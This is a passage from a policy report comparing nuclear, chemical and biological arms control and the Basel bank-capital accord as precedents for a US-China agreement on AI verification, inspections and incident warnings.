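Joining the agency obliged a state only to pay its dues. In return, the agency offered its members nuclear material, reactors, training and expert advice. It could send inspectors only if a state received nuclear help through the agency or asked for inspections.

Fischer recalls in *Looking back* that Eisenhower had given the IAEA four main tasks, and that by 1957 none of them was likely to be carried out soon. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 to the agency's fuel bank, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20, but almost none of it reached the agency. Countries that wanted a reactor found it simpler to deal directly with the supplier. By the end of 1959 the United States had signed nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries, partly because Congress wanted to choose who received American uranium. In 1958 the United States also accepted inspections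 by EURATOM, the nuclear agency of six Western European countries, in place of the IAEA's. This kept IAEA inspectors out of the region where nuclear power seemed most likely to grow, even though the United States had done more than any other country to create the IAEA.

India and several other developing countries opposed inspections, which some of them compared to neo-colonialism, and the Soviet Union sided with them. The board held 25 meetings on whether to recruit the first safeguards staff. The agency first had material to safeguard in 1959, when Canada supplied three tons of natural uranium to a Japanese research reactor, largely to get the safeguards system started. The first general rules, approved in 1961, covered only reactors with a thermal output of up to 100 megawatts, which were mostly research reactors. The agency carried out its first inspection in 1962, to verify the design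 of a small reactor in Norway. Inspectors had to give at least a week's notice, and the host government could reject individual inspectors and choose their route into the country.

The agency survived these years mainly because of its other work. It ran training courses, sent out experts and opened a laboratory near Vienna that helped hospitals calibrate their radiation instruments. Its assistance to developing countries came to about $2.3 million in 1961. Some observers wondered whether this work justified a new organization when older UN agencies could have done much of it. But the work gave poorer members a reason to stay and kept a staff in place until the politics changed.

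### Moscow changes its mind

In June 1963 the Soviet governor, Vassily Emelyanov, voted to extend safeguards to large power reactors. He told a surprised board that his country had always considered safeguards the agency's most important task. The Cuban missile crisis had brought the two powers closer, and Moscow regretted having helped China's nuclear programme before the two countries fell out. Fischer has no doubt that the main reason for the Soviet shift was fear of West Germany, whose nuclear industry was starting to grow. Washington was also worried about proliferation. France had tested a bomb in 1960, President Kennedy said there might be 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states by the mid-1970s, and China tested its own bomb in 1964.

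Fischer had reasons to present the agency's growth favourably, since he helped to negotiate its statute and spent most of his career there, and the agency published his book for its fortieth anniversary. But the figures support his account. In June 1964 the agency had safeguards agreements with 11 states, covering 36 reactors. By June 1970 it had agreements with 32 states, covering 82 reactors and other plants. The safeguards budget more than tripled between 1965 and 1970.

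Within a few years, heads of national atomic energy commissions had also replaced diplomats as the majority of governors on the board. The board had met 84 times in its first nine months but now needed only a few short sessions a year. This partly supports Asia Society's theory that agreements work when the people who understand a technology also have authority over it. But the quarrelsome early board had also included eminent nuclear officials, such as Emelyanov and Homi Bhabha, the founder of India's nuclear programme, and their expertise was of limited use until the US and Soviet governments wanted the same thing.

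### The identical drafts of August 1967

Ireland proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. A United Nations record of debates in an 18-nation committee in Geneva shows that the committee had separate American and Soviet drafts by early 1966. On 24 August 1967 the two governments, which jointly chaired the committee, submitted identical texts. In *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, President Johnson (1967) said the issue was now whether nations would keep a bad situation from becoming worse, rather than whether some countries had nuclear weapons and others did not.

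The drafts left Article III, on safeguards, blank because Moscow wanted IAEA inspectors in West Germany and the EURATOM countries wanted to keep their own system. The negotiators had settled easier points first. According to Nonproarchive's *Page 96 from rg 0383 ud-wx-1343-q container 2* (2023), which summarizes an American record of the talks, the Americans accepted a Soviet article on an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. They also agreed that the nuclear powers could veto amendments.

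Both governments wanted to agree on safeguards before other countries could exploit the gap. The State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* reports that the Soviet co-chairman, Alexei Roshchin, thought the treaty would be easier to defend at the UN once the two sides had done so. Moscow then offered a compromise, and the Americans sounded out their NATO allies on it, according to a US document in the National Security Archive. The final wording required each non-nuclear state to reach an agreement with the IAEA, but let several states negotiate one together, so EURATOM could keep its inspectors.

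The new draft of January 1968 had eleven articles instead of eight. One of the new articles promised non-nuclear states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use for digging canals. Another committed the parties to negotiate on disarmament, and the third protected the right to form regional nuclear-free zones. Non-nuclear states also got a first term limited to 25 years and regular conferences to review the treaty. They had complained that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, so the United States and Britain offered to open many of their own civilian plants to the IAEA. In June the Security Council welcomed promises of help for any non-nuclear state that faced a nuclear threat.

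The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. Its sponsors had compromised on much of the text, but they kept their weapons, their veto over amendments and their freedom from compulsory inspection. India refused to sign, and France and China stayed out until 1992.

### Comprehensive safeguards

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in March 1970, when the three sponsors and at least 40 other states had ratified it. Within weeks the IAEA's board set up a committee, open to every member, to write a standard safeguards agreement. Forty-eight states took part, and they finished in eight months with help from staff who had several years' experience of inspections. Under the new agreement, a non-nuclear state had to declare all its nuclear material in peaceful use, and the agency would verify the declaration. Inspectors on routine visits could go only to agreed "strategic points" in a plant,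 a restriction that the European industrial countries wanted.

| Date | Step | Who accepted inspection | What inspectors could check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 1957 | Statute takes effect | Nobody | Nothing |
| 1959 | First safeguards | Japan | Three tons of uranium |
| June 1964 | Four months after the board extends the rules to large reactors | 11 states | 36 reactors |
| June 1970 | Three months after the treaty takes effect | 32 states | 82 reactors and other plants |
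| 1977 | Comprehensive agreements with EURATOM and Japan take effect | EURATOM's five non-nuclear members and Japan | All the nuclear material they declared |

Even then, inspectors mostly saw what governments chose to declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that the discovery depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. The IAEA did not adopt a standard text giving inspectors wider access to undeclared sites until 1997, forty years after its founding.

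The comprehensive agreements required each government to set up a system to account for and control its own nuclear material, so that inspectors would have records to verify. Japan wanted the same favourable terms as EURATOM, and the agency granted them on condition that Japan build a national system as effective and independent as EURATOM's. This is the best evidence so far that an international promise could lead governments to build authority over AI at home. But Japan had a strong incentive because it wanted equal treatment with its European competitors, and a promise to exchange warnings gives Washington and Beijing a weaker one.

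### What an AI body could borrow

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA and the chemical weapons regime the strongest precedents for binding AI rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* makes the more modest point that an AI agency's safeguards could start small and evolve, as the IAEA's did.

The nuclear record supports the modest lesson, with one important condition. The IAEA's inspections hardly grew until both great powers feared that third countries would get the bomb. They then grew fast, but not because officials had gradually come to trust them. The earlier years supplied a staff, a legal text and some practice, but these did not guarantee the agency more work. When experts discussed in 1958 how to police a nuclear test ban, the IAEA seemed the obvious choice, but Western governments wanted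 to confine it to peaceful activities. The test ban treaty of 1996 created a separate organization to verify compliance.

The US and Chinese governments both fear that terrorists or criminals will use AI to make weapons or attack infrastructure, and an AI body could start by addressing that threat. But unlike West Germany, a terrorist group cannot sign a treaty or admit inspectors. To keep dangerous models from such groups, the two governments would have to control what their own companies release.

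The most serious difference between the two cases is that the nuclear treaty lets its founders inspect everyone else, whereas most of the danger from AI is inside the founding countries. An AI agency that exempted its founders would miss nearly all the frontier and provoke resentment. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the IAEA's legitimacy as adequate but finds that non-nuclear states have little control over how the regime enforces its rules and have consistently contested the nuclear powers' privileges.

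Enforcement would be just as lopsided. *Governing dual-use technologies* points out that the agency cannot punish anyone. It can only report a violation to its members and the Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* notes that North Korea left the treaty in 2003 with limited consequences.

### Where AI differs from uranium

Nuclear inspectors check whether any material is missing. In 1967 ten of them followed ten tons of used fuel through a reprocessing plant in New York State and could account for all but 0.3 per cent of the nuclear material. This method can reveal stolen plutonium because the total falls, but it can't reveal a copied model because the original is still there. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* warns that proposals for an "IAEA for AI" which do not solve this kind of problem will copy the agency's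 form without the knowledge it depends on. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* suggests replacing uranium tracking with logs of who downloads and uses a model, but a log can't record copies made from a download.

Many verification proposals start with AI chips because they are easier to count than models. But an inspector can learn less from chips than from nuclear fuel. Used fuel carries chemical traces of what happened in the reactor, while an ordinary chip looks the same whether it was used to train a weather model or a cyberweapon.

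Governments also had more control over nuclear technology than they have over AI. When the IAEA opened, US law still allowed only the government to own fissile material, and state commissions ran most other countries' nuclear programmes. A government that agreed to inspections was often opening its own buildings. Private companies own the leading AI models, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that industry could capture an AI agency.

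The same paper notes that AI develops quickly relative to diplomacy. Reactors changed slowly enough that the standard safeguards agreement of 1971 is still in use. After approving it, governments took about six years to bring West Germany and Japan fully under inspection. At the rate MIRI cites, the computation needed for a given AI capability would fall more than 700-fold in that time. An AI agency would therefore need authority to revise its own thresholds, which the founders of the nuclear safeguards system were careful not to give away.

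Because of these differences, some researchers propose combining the IAEA's functions with those of bodies for aviation, climate science and physics research. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes these proposals.

The treaty's bargain would also be hard to repeat for AI. Most non-nuclear states gave up a weapon they did not have in return for help with civilian nuclear technology, which they wanted. Civilian and military uses were never perfectly distinct. India called its 1974 nuclear test peaceful, and the agency then had to make its agreements with countries outside the treaty rule out all nuclear explosive devices. With AI, the two uses can hardly be separated, because a model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker.

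As Ho and colleagues suggest, the founders of an AI body could still offer computing power or model access to states that accept safeguards. In the 1960s, nearly all of the United States' nuclear partners objected when it told them to accept IAEA inspectors, but they gave way because they depended on American reactors and fuel. The United States has similar leverage today through advanced chips, but much less through models, because a government that disliked the conditions on an American model could download a Chinese one without promising anything.

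## Chemical and biological weapons: two treaties that followed US-Soviet agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union exempted themselves from compulsory inspection under the nuclear treaty. In 1971 they settled a biological weapons treaty that has no inspectors. The chemical weapons treaty, which Washington and Moscow signed in January 1993, lets foreign inspectors into the factories of every member, including their own. The biological and chemical treaties both followed US-Soviet agreement, so something else must explain why only the chemical treaty gained inspectors.

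| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opened for signature | April 1972 | January 1993 |
| Took effect | March 1975 | April 1997 |
| Members | Nearly 190 | 193 |
| Permanent staff | About four | About 500 |
| Declared stockpiles | No duty to declare any | About 72,000 metric tons, in eight countries |
| Inspections by mid-1999 | None | More than 500 |
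| Where a complaint goes | The UN Security Council | The treaty's own council and inspectors |

### The biological convention

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but governments could still make and store them. In the late 1960s Moscow wanted a single treaty to ban both kinds completely. Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, because they were the simpler problem. In November 1969 President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stocks.

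According to a newspaper report, Press' *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971), Moscow criticized the British draft for two years, then suddenly presented a similar one in March 1971. On 5 August the United States and the Soviet bloc submitted texts that were identical except for the title. The Geneva disarmament committee finished its work on 28 September, less than eight weeks later. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes the superpowers' agreement as the start of the final stage.

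In this case, agreement between the two powers clearly opened the way to a treaty, although the idea was British. It also weakened the treaty. Britain had wanted the UN Secretary-General to investigate any alleged use of biological weapons. The joint text instead sent complaints to the Security Council, where both powers have a veto.

Washington could accept a biological weapons treaty without inspectors because it expected to lose little if Moscow cheated. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) explains that soldiers at the time saw little use for biological weapons because they could not predict their effects on a battlefield. Armies had used chemical weapons repeatedly, so the American and British governments would not accept such a simple ban on them. The 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi on nuclear decisions resembles the biological convention in that each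 government promised to forgo something it thought it didn't want.

### The Soviet programme

Soviet leaders did want biological weapons. Soon after signing the convention, they set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business while developing weapons for the military. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. Western intelligence agencies suspected it existed but learned its scale only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

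One strong clue came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When American officials asked about it in 1980, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had been responsible.

Sverdlovsk is a warning for the AI incident channel. A Soviet official who told the truth would have admitted to an illegal weapons programme as well as an accident, and no promise to treat notices as blameless would have persuaded him. The victims also lived in the Soviet Union, so no foreign government could see the damage. Washington and Beijing can expect honest notices about commercial AI agents, but probably not about an accident inside a secret military project.

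### Attempts to add checks

Members of the convention agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. For decades, fewer than half did so in a typical year, and nobody checks the reports. The Soviet Union submitted reports while Biopreparat was still operating.

In September 1992 Britain, Russia and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites. In 1994 Russian officials toured two plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer, but Western officials never gained entry to Russia's main military laboratories. The visits soon stopped, and American drug companies became a powerful lobby against routine inspections.

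Dando and Whitby (2025), who campaigned to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, recall that a conference of all its members agreed in September 1994 to negotiate additions to it. By 2001 the negotiators had a draft of about 200 pages that provided for declarations, visits and a permanent organization. The US delegation rejected it that July, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger military and commercial secrets.

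The American objection had some merit. A vaccine factory can use the same equipment as a weapons factory, and its staff can sterilize the tanks before inspectors arrive. A government can also destroy its whole stock and regrow it later from a few cells. The draft's supporters did not expect to catch every cheat, but they thought visits would have made an operation the size of Biopreparat much harder to hide.

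The members tried again in December 2022, setting up a working group on subjects including compliance and verification. In December 2024 the group failed to reach the consensus it needed for a package of modest steps, including a body to advise on new science. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using AI to verify compliance. The next full review of the convention is due by the end of 2027. Dando and Whitby note that specialists have written numerous detailed assessments of verification in recent years, so the members have ideas to draw on.

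Governments that try to add inspections to an existing treaty may have little to bargain with. In 1971, a government that wanted inspections could have refused to sign the Biological Weapons Convention without them. Once nearly every country had promised to give up biological weapons, supporters of inspections had little left to withhold from opponents. This is the best argument against leaving verification until later, and it applies to any limit on AI training that the US and China might agree to without a way of checking it. The argument is weaker for a duty to warn of incidents, because the two governments would still have limits on training to bargain over.

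### What the two powers added to the chemical talks

Members of the biological convention also promised to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. Senator Edmund Muskie (1971), in *Ban on Biological Weapons*, hoped the convention would be a first step towards eliminating those weapons too, but a chemical weapons treaty took another 21 years.

Bernauer reports that systematic talks on chemical weapons began only in 1980, when the Geneva conference set up a special body for them. By 1984 the negotiators had agreed on the structure of a common draft. That year Vice President George Bush presented an American text with "challenge" inspections, which let one member send inspectors to any suspected site in another member's territory. A paper from the Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, a German political foundation, calls this "nothing short of revolutionary" for its time. The Soviet Union accepted compulsory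 challenge inspections in 1987. Meanwhile, Iraq's large-scale use of chemical weapons against Iran had made a ban more urgent.

All this happened before the two powers signed their first bilateral agreement on the subject. On 23 September 1989, in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, Secretary of State James Baker and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed a memorandum with two phases. In the first, each government would tell the other how many tons of chemical weapons it had, of which types, and where. It would also choose some military sites and two commercial chemical plants for the other side to visit. In the second, they would exchange detailed inventories and carry out inspections, including some at sites the host had not declared.

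The timing limits how much this can have shaped the convention. The two sides finished the first phase in February 1991, according to a US government fact sheet, *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996). Negotiators in Geneva completed the convention in September 1992. The two sides did not exchange detailed inventories until 1994, and each then carried out five inspections. Those inspections could still have helped the officials preparing to enforce the convention, but the Federation of American Scientists says the American inspectors gained experience useful for it only "to some extent".

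The memorandum also took more from the Geneva talks than it contributed to them. Its definitions and reporting forms came from the draft convention, which about 40 countries had negotiated, and its inspectors were to follow the draft's procedures. The rules therefore passed from the larger group to the two countries, not the other way around.

In June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a second agreement, the *Agreement on Destruction and Non-Production of Chemical Weapons* (U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1990). Both countries would stop making chemical weapons and cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each by the end of 2002, with inspectors permanently present at the destruction plants. Russia later declared about 40,000 tons and the United States about 28,000, so each would have destroyed more than four-fifths of its stock.

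The agreement never took effect. The two governments had agreed to write the inspection procedures by the end of 1990 but did not finish them. Russia also struggled to pay for destruction plants, and in 1996 its prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, said the agreement had outlived its usefulness.

One part of the 1990 agreement might have damaged the convention. The two powers planned to keep up to 500 tons each until eight years after the convention took effect. A special conference would then decide whether enough countries had joined for everyone to destroy the rest, and a decision to do so would need the support of states that had declared chemical weapons. Many other countries disliked letting the owners of these weapons keep some while everyone else gave them up at once. Bush dropped the idea in May 1991, and the convention requires every member to destroy its whole stock.

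The bilateral steps did provide reassurance. The two powers owned more than 90 per cent of the chemical weapons that governments later declared, and few other countries would have trusted a ban if those two had seemed unwilling to disarm. Their public promise to destroy most of their stocks without waiting for the convention made a ban more credible. But the data they exchanged reassured only the two governments, which had agreed to keep it confidential. Even between them the reassurance was incomplete. In 1992 a Russian chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed that Moscow had secretly developed a new family of nerve agents, later known as Novichok, during the talks.

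The Chemical Weapons Convention could probably have succeeded without the Wyoming memorandum or the 1990 agreement, but success would have been very unlikely if either the United States or the Soviet Union had refused inspection. The two countries expressed their willingness to accept it mainly in Geneva, in front of the other negotiators.

### How inspectors got into private plants

The convention was the first arms control treaty to affect private industry on a large scale. The United States had about 20,000 chemical plants, with roughly a third of the world's capacity, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment. Many chemicals that go into weapons also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, and a chemist can turn it into mustard agent in one step.

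American chemical companies once lobbied against the Geneva Protocol. They learned from public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange during the Vietnam War that military work could ruin their reputation, and by 1978 they no longer made chemical weapons. Their trade association began to support a ban that year, partly because it wanted to help write the rules rather than have them imposed. In June 1991, the association and its foreign counterparts asked negotiators to cover many more plants so that the burden would not fall mostly on Western companies. The US government resisted part of this proposal because it wanted to keep routine inspectors out of some sensitive military sites.

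Negotiators learned most of what they knew about trade secrets from trial inspections that governments ran on their own territory, rather than from the Wyoming visits. West Germany tested the draft rules at a commercial plant in February 1989. In an American trial at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, the organizers told one of the company's chemical engineers, who did not know the plant, to spy on it. By looking around and reading plant records, he learned enough about the production process to save a competitor significant time and money.

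The Office of Technology Assessment considered this close to a worst case. The engineer had two and a half days to spy, no inspection work to do, and less supervision than his colleagues. But he succeeded without stealing anything, just by knowing what to look for, and a real inspector would need the same expertise to do the job properly.

Other trials tested ways to limit what inspectors learn. In a second American trial, the host company kept sensitive drawings in a locked container at the plant, where inspectors could consult them on later visits but not take them away. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) describes four British trials at military sites. Britain concluded from these that inspectors could do their work even at nuclear weapons storage sites if they entered only some of the buildings, which they chose at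 random.

The convention combines several of these methods under the name "managed access". A company may cover equipment, switch off computers and ask inspectors to analyse samples on the premises and test only for chemicals the treaty controls. If it keeps inspectors out of an area, the host government must offer another way to settle their doubts. A government can reject individual inspectors in advance, and inspectors must keep secrets for five years after they leave the job.

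The rules are strictest for the most dangerous chemicals. The table shows the terms for routine visits.

| Chemicals | Yearly amount that a plant must declare | Notice of a visit | Longest visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1: nerve agents and others with little commercial use | 100 grams | 24 hours | Set for each plant |
| Schedule 2: thiodiglycol and others with moderate use | 1 kilogram to 1 ton, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
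| Schedule 3: phosgene and others that industry uses in bulk | 30 tons | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The study for Congress judged that such visits would increase industrial espionage only marginally, since a competitor could more easily bribe an employee. Too much secrecy is also a danger. Participants at Pugwash's *Noordwijk meeting on CWC Implementation* (1998) pointed out that the confidentiality rules were meant to protect business information, not to keep chemical weapons secret.

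### The inspectorate at work

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) began work in The Hague in 1997. By mid-June 1999, its staff had carried out more than 500 inspections in 29 countries, about 120 of them at commercial plants, according to the Friedrich Ebert Stiftung's paper. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both many years late. Chinese plants have hosted hundreds of inspections, so neither the United States nor China can claim that allowing foreign inspectors into private factories is unthinkable.

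American companies came under the system late because the government first needed legal authority over them. Congress passed the necessary law only in October 1998, almost 18 months after the convention took effect. The law lets the Department of Commerce obtain a warrant when a company refuses to admit inspectors, and the first visits to American commercial plants followed in 2000. The convention also requires every member to name a national authority to deal with the OPCW. This supports the hope of Asia Society's analysts that an international promise can lead governments to build authority at home. But this promise was a binding treaty with deadlines, and officials had spent years preparing companies for it.

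Congress also weakened the system. The 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, an exception the convention does not contain. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so these inspections have mattered less than their inventors hoped. Openly accusing another government strains relations, and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

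The convention has not stopped every violation. Syria joined in 2013 under a US-Russian deal and declared a stockpile of about 1,300 tons, but OPCW investigators later found that its air force had continued to use chemical weapons. After the 2018 Novichok attack in Salisbury, England, the OPCW confirmed which poison was used but had no mandate to identify the attackers.

### From chemical plants to AI laboratories

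Managed access would suit an AI laboratory. Inspectors could run their tests on the company's own computers and leave with only the results, much as chemical inspectors can analyse samples on site. They could read training records in a locked room. The United States and China could each reject an inspector from the other country whom they suspected of spying.

But AI models are more like biological weapons than chemical ones. Inspectors can count tons of mustard agent, but a government that deletes a forbidden model can restore it from one hidden copy, as it could regrow anthrax. The chemical convention is therefore a better guide to protecting secrets during inspections than to finding hidden models.

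AI companies also have less reason to cooperate. Chemical companies had already given up making weapons, so they could support a ban on products they didn't sell. A limit on frontier models would restrict what AI companies most want to sell. Inspectors would also have to return to the same handful of leading laboratories, and people qualified to judge the work would often have come from a competitor. The Office of Technology Assessment described the same problem with chemical engineers. One solution it reported was to keep former inspectors out of private industry for at least five years, which would be hard to impose on AI researchers with much better offers elsewhere.

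Washington and Beijing could find out how serious the problem is before negotiating. Each could hold a mock inspection at one of its own AI companies and ask an engineer from another domestic company to learn as much as possible. If the engineer came away with a valuable training method, officials would know what to shield next time. Neither government would need the other's agreement to do this, just as the trial at Luling required none from Moscow.

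## Bank capital and climate: bilateral agreements that other countries joined

The nuclear and chemical treaties came to rely on international inspectors. The 1988 Basel Accord on bank capital and the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change left enforcement to national governments. Each followed a deal between two states, announced 18 months before the Basel Accord and 13 months before the Paris Agreement.

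| | Bank capital | Climate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step by two states | US-UK proposal, January 1987 | US-China announcement, November 2014 |
| Wider agreement | Basel Accord, July 1988 | Paris Agreement, December 2015 |
| What members promise | To hold their banks to a common minimum | To set their own targets and report on them |
| Who carries it out | Bank supervisors | Whichever ministries have the power |
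| Who checks | Home supervisors and, since 2012, other members | Experts who review national reports |
| How others joined | Many copied the rules without joining the committee | They submitted pledges through the UN |

### What a capital ratio does

Most of the money a bank lends belongs to other people. Its capital is, roughly, the part that belongs to its owners, which absorbs losses first. If a bank has lent $100 million, and $5 million of that came from shareholders, its capital ratio is 5 per cent, and its borrowers can default on $5 million before depositors lose anything.

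Capital protects the public but makes a bank less competitive. Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, imagines two banks with $100 in assets each, one with $5 in capital and the other with $2.50. If both sets of shareholders want a 50 per cent return, the safer bank has to earn $2.50 and the riskier one only $1.25, so the riskier bank can charge its customers less. If a government makes its banks hold more capital, they therefore lose business to foreign banks unless other governments do the same. Governments that want AI companies to spend time and money on safety tests have the same problem.

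American regulators took up the idea of common rules after the Latin American debt crisis. The nine largest US banks had lent Mexico, Argentina and Brazil sums equal to 140 per cent of their capital, according to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, and all three countries could no longer pay. The US government wanted the International Monetary Fund to lend the countries enough to keep up their payments, which required $8.4 billion from Congress. Members of Congress did not want to be seen bailing out the banks, so they demanded stricter capital rules in return.

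The regulators had little power to impose such rules at the time. Blom (2011), in *Banking on the public*, reports that bankers had successfully challenged the regulators' authority to set capital levels under existing law. Congress responded with the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983, which subjected all US banks to a capital standard. Congress also told the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to seek an international agreement, because the banks complained that foreign competitors would gain.

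In March 1984, Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker took the idea to a committee of bank supervisors from twelve countries, which meets in Basel, Switzerland. One insider recalled that the other members "greeted [it] with a yawn". They had already tried to define capital together and had ended up with six tiers, which allowed everyone to carry on as before.

### Washington, London and Tokyo

In January 1986 the American regulators published their own proposal, which tied the capital a bank needed to the riskiness of its business. The existing rules required as much capital for a safe government bond as for a risky loan, and none for guarantees and other promises that did not appear on a bank's balance sheet. These promises were growing quickly. *The Risk-based Capital Agreement* (1987), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that one kind, standby letters of credit,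 rose from 7.6 per cent of total assets at the ten largest US banking companies at the end of 1981 to 11.6 per cent in mid-1985.

Most banks supported the proposal in principle, but many objected that it would not apply to foreign banks. That autumn the regulators put it aside and began talks with the Bank of England, which had used a risk-based system since 1980. The two sides published a joint proposal on 8 January 1987, after only three months of talks.

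The Bank of England and Federal Reserve Board's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) sorted a bank's assets into five groups. A bank would count a loan to a company at its full value, a long-term bond from its own government at 25 per cent, and cash at zero, then divide its capital by the total. In a footnote, two of the three American agencies disagreed with the treatment of government bonds. The regulators had agreed how to measure capital but not the most important number, which was how much of it banks should hold. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) said only that they would set a common minimum, and expressed hope that Japan and other leading economies would follow.

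*Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals for International Convergence* (Lichtenstein, 1988) notes that the American agencies deferred final action until more countries had joined them and Britain. The bilateral agreement therefore served mainly to bring in other countries, partly through the threat that banks from countries with different rules could lose access to New York and London, the two largest financial centres.

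Japan was the first country to come under pressure. Its officials had publicly supported closer cooperation between supervisors, but its Ministry of Finance saw no need for the country's banks to hold more capital. According to Blom, the United States then postponed licences for several Japanese banks that wanted to enter the American market, and Japan joined the talks.

The hardest issue was "hidden reserves", the unrealized gains on shares that Japanese banks owned. If a bank had bought shares for $100 million and they had risen to $300 million, it had $200 million in hidden reserves. Japanese rules let it count 70 per cent of this, or $140 million, as capital, while American and British rules let it count none. The three governments settled on 45 per cent, or $90 million, and had an agreement by September 1987.

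Serious negotiations moved to the committee in Basel only after this, and the smaller members complained that the large ones had left them out. Markus Lusser of the Swiss National Bank warned that such methods could make countries less willing to cooperate. The members still disagreed about what to count as capital. Germany wanted a strict definition, while France wanted to include the reserves its banks had built up against bad loans. They solved this by dividing capital into two tiers. The first contained shareholders' money and disclosed reserves, which everyone accepted, and the second was a list of other items from which each country could choose.

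The central bank governors approved the accord in July 1988. By the end of 1992, banks had to hold capital equal to 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets, at least half of it from the first tier. A bank with $100 million in company loans would need $8 million in capital, while one with $100 million in home mortgages, which counted at half their value, would need $4 million.

### A committee without legal power

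The Basel Committee's *Charter* states that the committee makes decisions by consensus and that they have no legal force. The committee generally meets three times a year, and most of its secretariat staff are on loan from national authorities.

Its influence comes from the people who attend. The charter expects each representative to be a senior official with the authority to commit their institution. After agreeing on a standard, these officials write it into national rules, and their examiners check whether the banks comply. They can do this because they already have legal power over the banks. This is some of the best support for Asia Society's theory about expertise and authority. By contrast, CAISI's director could explain a dangerous test result to Chinese colleagues but could not promise that any American company would act on it.

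The rules spread well beyond the committee's members. The Federal Reserve Board and Treasury Department's *Capital Equivalency Report* (1992) examined 22 foreign countries whose banks held about 97 per cent of foreign-owned banking assets in the United States. Twenty used risk-based rules, and ten of these, including South Korea, Mexico and Israel, had adopted the accord's principles without belonging to the committee. By the late 1990s more than 100 countries had put the accord into effect, according to Quillin, although nobody enforced it or campaigned systematically for its adoption.

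Access to the American market probably helped the accord spread. A bank from a country that followed the accord had to meet the accord's capital minimum before it could open in the United States. A bank from any other country had to give American officials enough information to judge its capital by comparable standards. A foreign government could therefore make entry easier for its banks by adopting the accord. This cannot explain every case, since many of the hundred countries had few banks that wanted to open in the United States. Their supervisors may have wanted to show investors that they were applying the international standard.

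Countries outside the committee had no vote on rules that could harm them. Under the accord, a bank needed no capital to lend to the government of a member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A foreign-currency loan to any other government needed the full 8 per cent, however sound that government's finances were. Blom observes that this rule must have been less controversial because those governments were absent from the talks. The committee now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. China joined in 2009, so American and Chinese officials have spent years negotiating common rules there for banks that both governments consider strategically important.

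The system has two weaknesses that an AI body would probably share. First, members can be slow to adopt the rules. The committee finished its third set of capital rules in 2017, but American regulators did not propose their version of the last part until July 2023. Second, companies can obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Under the 1988 accord, a loan to a first-rate corporation required as much capital as a loan to a heavily indebted start-up that paid more interest, so banks had a reason to prefer the start-up. Banks also repackaged loans to move them off their balance sheets. Oatley cites a Federal Reserve estimate that securities used to avoid capital rules in this way came to more than a quarter of the total assets of the ten largest US banks.

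Regulators took almost six years to prepare the accord's replacement, which they published in 2004. It let large banks use their own models to estimate their risks. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people stopped trusting the results, and the Basel Committee found that banks' calculations varied worryingly. In 2012 its members began reviewing one another's rules, and many countries corrected theirs. An AI agreement based on the amount of computation used in training would encourage similar avoidance. A developer could stop just below the threshold and make the model more capable in other ways, such as giving it more time to work on each answer.

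### A shared problem or American pressure?

Political scientists disagree about why the accord succeeded. Kapstein argues that international banking had outgrown national regulation, that officials came to understand the risks in similar ways, and that the United States and Britain led them to a solution. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, reply that the accord offered no joint gains. They argue that American politicians set out to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones because they wanted to satisfy voters angry about the debt crisis without hurting American banks. In this account, the other governments agreed only after the United States used its market power to make the existing arrangements impossible to keep.

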